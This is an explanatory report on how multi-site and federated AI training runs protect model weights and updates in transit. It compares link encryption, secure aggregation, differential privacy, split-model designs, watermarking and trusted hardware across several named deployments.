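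Google's approach to encrypting data in transit has changed. In an older whitepaper, Google promised to encrypt data that moved outside physical boundaries it controlled, much like Microsoft's rule for MACsec. The newer document says that encryption removes the need to trust the lower layers of the network.

Both providers list exceptions. Google's document doesn't cover the very fast connections between the chips of an AI supercomputer. Google also doesn't automatically encrypt traffic between customers' virtual machines when the machines use external network addresses. Microsoft's main exception is ExpressRoute, which connects a customer's own building to Azure over a private line. Traffic on its private peering option isn't encrypted unless the customer arranges it, for example with a virtual private network or, on some connections, with MACsec. A developer that trained one model partly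 in its own building and partly in Azure could therefore have an unencrypted link between the two, even though Azure encrypts traffic between its own data centres.

Recorded traffic is also a long-term risk, because a future quantum computer might break the key exchanges that most systems use. ALTS already combines an ordinary key exchange with one designed to resist such computers. The pair masks in Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol come from an ordinary Diffie–Hellman exchange, so an eavesdropper who had recorded the public keys could recover the masks with such a computer. A developer that replaced up-to-date link encryption with that protocol would leave the total of the updates visible and also weaken the protection of recorded traffic.

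### What a wiretapper can still learn or steal

Link encryption hides the weights, training data, token counts and instructions that sites exchange, but only between the two points that hold the keys. An attacker who controls a server at one of the sites can read the weights in memory without tapping the link. An aggregator that decrypts the updates to add them can also read them.

How much a stolen key reveals depends on what the sites send. Google periodically changes the keys for traffic between virtual machines, so each key exposes only a limited stretch of traffic. This protects gradients well, because a thief would need a long series of them to follow the model. But in a DiLoCo run with a central server, a single download contains all the current weights, so a key that works for a couple of minutes may be enough to steal the model.

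Encryption also leaves the timing of the messages visible. Palanciyan and colleagues measured rounds that lasted 348 seconds with 100 local steps and 1,881 seconds with 1,000. An eavesdropper on such a link would see bursts of data separated by long quiet periods. From these, they could tell how many rounds the sites had completed, when training had paused and whether a site had dropped out. If they also knew roughly how many chips each site had, they could estimate how much computation had gone into the model.

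The sites could hide this pattern by sending meaningless encrypted data during the quiet periods. In rounds with 100 local steps, communication took about 95 seconds, so filling the whole round at the same rate would almost quadruple the traffic. With 1,000 local steps, it would multiply the traffic by about 21. A slower, constant stream would add less traffic, but updates would arrive later, and the sites would have to continue training while they waited. Masks and Gaussian noise don't hide the pattern because they leave the timing of the messages unchanged.

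### What frontier developers have disclosed

Microsoft has given the clearest public account of frontier training across several sites. *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the AI WAN, a dedicated optical network that joins Microsoft's Fairwater data centres because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Microsoft says it added more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft general manager for Azure infrastructure, says the sites can all support one training job. TechInformed lists OpenAI among the network's users.

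Microsoft's rule about MACsec probably applies to the AI WAN, since that network also carries Azure traffic between data centres. However, the rule appears in general guidance for cloud customers and doesn't name the AI WAN.

No frontier developer seems to have said publicly that it uses secure aggregation or differential privacy to protect updates between its own sites. Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, but did so to limit what the finished model memorises. Companies seldom publish details of their network security, so some may use these methods without disclosing it.

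### Joint training by the US weapons laboratories

Public research institutions have described their multi-site systems in more detail. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports on joint training by three US nuclear weapons laboratories: Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos. A central server coordinates the training. Restricted data stay at the laboratory that holds them, and only model weights travel between the sites.

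The laboratories send these weights through Secure Shell (SSH) tunnels. SSH lets two computers check each other's identity and encrypts everything sent between them, so network equipment along the way can't read the weights. The training program at each laboratory opens the tunnel from inside, so the laboratory doesn't have to accept connections from outside.

The teams first tested the system by training existing Llama models of up to 70 billion weights on public scientific papers. They then moved it to classified machines, including the supercomputer El Capitan, and used it to train models on proprietary data from all three laboratories. Each copy of the largest test model is about 130 GB. Kotevska and colleagues attribute this size to 32-bit numbers, but it matches 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes per weight.

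The tunnels protect the weights and the training data against a wiretap, but they don't stop the server or another laboratory from searching the weights it receives for traces of restricted data. Kotevska and colleagues say that other controls and reviews before release manage this risk. They recommend combining encryption, secure aggregation, differential privacy and secure hardware according to the threat, but they don't say that this run used secure aggregation or differential privacy.

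They are also cautious about how well such methods work at this scale. Researchers have demonstrated the newer ways of reducing the harm from noise in controlled settings, but not on deployed frontier-scale systems. No one has established how much information leaks from shared weights under realistic conditions at that scale. The laboratories' system is therefore good evidence that encrypted tunnels are practical for joint training, but not that the exchanged weights reveal little about the data.

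The same paper covers two cloud-based federated projects that handle health data. Their participants also communicate with the server over encrypted channels. Privacy law, rather than a laboratory's security rules, determines what they may share.

### Public data on three supercomputers

Palanciyan and colleagues had much less to protect from a wiretapper, because they trained a small model on C4, a public text collection. Their main problem was getting updates through the different networks of three institutions.

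The team could send weights in two ways. Messages smaller than 2 GiB could go over gRPC, a common system for calls between programs, and larger ones went through a file store over HTTP. Frontier, the American machine, reaches the internet through a proxy, an intermediary that forwards web requests. The proxy cut off long gRPC connections, so the team had to use short HTTP requests there.

Palanciyan and colleagues don't mention encryption, secure aggregation or differential privacy. The traffic may still have been encrypted, since both gRPC and HTTP can run over an encrypted connection. To keep a model secret, the encryption would have to continue through the proxy to the central server. If it ended at the proxy, whoever ran the proxy could copy the weights.

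Secure aggregation would also fit poorly with how this run handled missing sites. The system allows any number of sites in a round, even just one. In the three-site run, the Finnish and American machines trained together and then left, and the Dutch machine continued alone. When only one site takes part, the total is that site's update, so secure aggregation can't hide it from the server.

Masks on the updates would also leave the coordinator's assignments of training data open, whereas link encryption hides them along with the weights.

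### A model divided among strangers

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a system that protects the weights differently. Their company, Pluralis, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over the internet for 40 days in May and June 2026. The 330 contributing computers, most with consumer graphics cards, belonged to outsiders whom the company couldn't trust as a developer trusts its own sites.

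Agora divides the model's layers into seven consecutive stages. Each computer called a worker holds the weights of one stage, so a contributor's worker has only part of the model. Other computers, called trainers, hold no weights. They send each piece of text through one worker per stage and pass the intermediate results along. Outsiders could join only the five middle stages, because Pluralis ran the first and last itself.

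Workers in the same stage still have to keep their weights similar. Every 20 steps, they average a different 5% of the weights, so they cover the whole stage in 400 steps. Someone who could read all of a worker's averaging traffic would have a copy of that stage after 400 steps, with some parts slightly older than others. To get the whole model, that person would have to read the same traffic from a worker in each of the seven stages.

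In Agora, a central service called the Authorizer decides who may join and gives each admitted computer a signed credential. When two computers connect, each checks the other's credential and confirms that the other holds the matching secret key. This keeps out anyone who hasn't been admitted, including someone who has copied a credential without its key. The check doesn't encrypt traffic, but Agora uses libp2p, networking software that normally does.

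The system doesn't use secure aggregation. Computers run by Pluralis receive each worker's weights separately and then average them. The published training procedure also adds no noise to the gradients. In the paper, "DP" stands for data parallelism, not differential privacy.

In the run that Avraham and colleagues describe, Pluralis operated computers in every stage and regularly saved copies of the weights to cloud storage, so it could have assembled the complete model. This conflicts with their claim that no single party ever possesses the full weights. Dividing the model did limit what any one contributor could take. It might also help a developer that rents a site it doesn't fully trust, but the sites would then have to exchange intermediate results for every batch. Agora had to compress those results about a hundredfold to send them over home internet connections.

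| Run | What crosses the links | Who has the whole model | Protection described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories | Full weights | The server and each laboratory | SSH tunnels and release reviews |
| Three supercomputers | Weight changes and full weights | The server and each site | None |
| Agora | Intermediate results and parts of one stage's weights | Pluralis | One stage per worker and signed credentials |

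A participant that legitimately holds the whole model could also leak it. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory news page describes TraMark, a method that gives each participant's copy its own invisible watermark. The owner can identify the source of a leaked copy by querying it, without access to its weights. In a developer's run, a watermark might also show which site's link a thief had tapped, because the stolen download would carry that site's mark. The watermark would help only after the theft. The researchers have tested TraMark in experiments, but not in a deployed training run.

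### Phones and secure hardware

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses secure aggregation and differential privacy. Google researchers reported in 2023 that they had trained more than twenty of its language models with differential privacy, and had also used secure aggregation for two of them. The differential privacy guarantee covers everything one phone contributes. Thousands of phones take part in each round, so the noise needed to hide one of them can be small compared with the sum of their updates, an advantage that a developer with four sites doesn't have.

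The adversary also differs. The two methods protect phone users from Google's server and from people who study the finished model. Neither is meant to keep the model secret from the phones, which need it to predict the next word.

Other organisations can use secure aggregation without building it themselves. Flower's *Secure Aggregation Protocols* offers two optional versions, SecAgg and the more general SecAgg+. Palanciyan and colleagues built their system on Flower, and the weapons laboratories tested the same framework, but either group may have left secure aggregation off.

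Secure hardware can replace the masks. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose memory should be unreadable to the computer's owner and to other programs. The processor can also produce a signed statement of which program is running there, which is called attestation. A phone checks this statement, then encrypts its data so that only the approved program can read it. The program adds up the contributions and releases only the result.

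In 2025, Google described a system of this kind that finds new words many Gboard users type and adds noise before releasing the results. The method requires trusting the hardware's maker, whereas masks rely on cryptography and on enough honest participants. But phones don't have to agree on masks with one another, and the program can check individual contributions before adding them, which is difficult when they are masked. Kotevska and colleagues recommend trusted execution and attestation for the most sensitive environments.

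A developer that had to put its aggregator in a rented building could run it in such an environment. The sites would encrypt their updates for the approved program, so neither a wiretapper nor the building's staff should be able to read them. The program would also have to encrypt the new weights before returning them to the sites.
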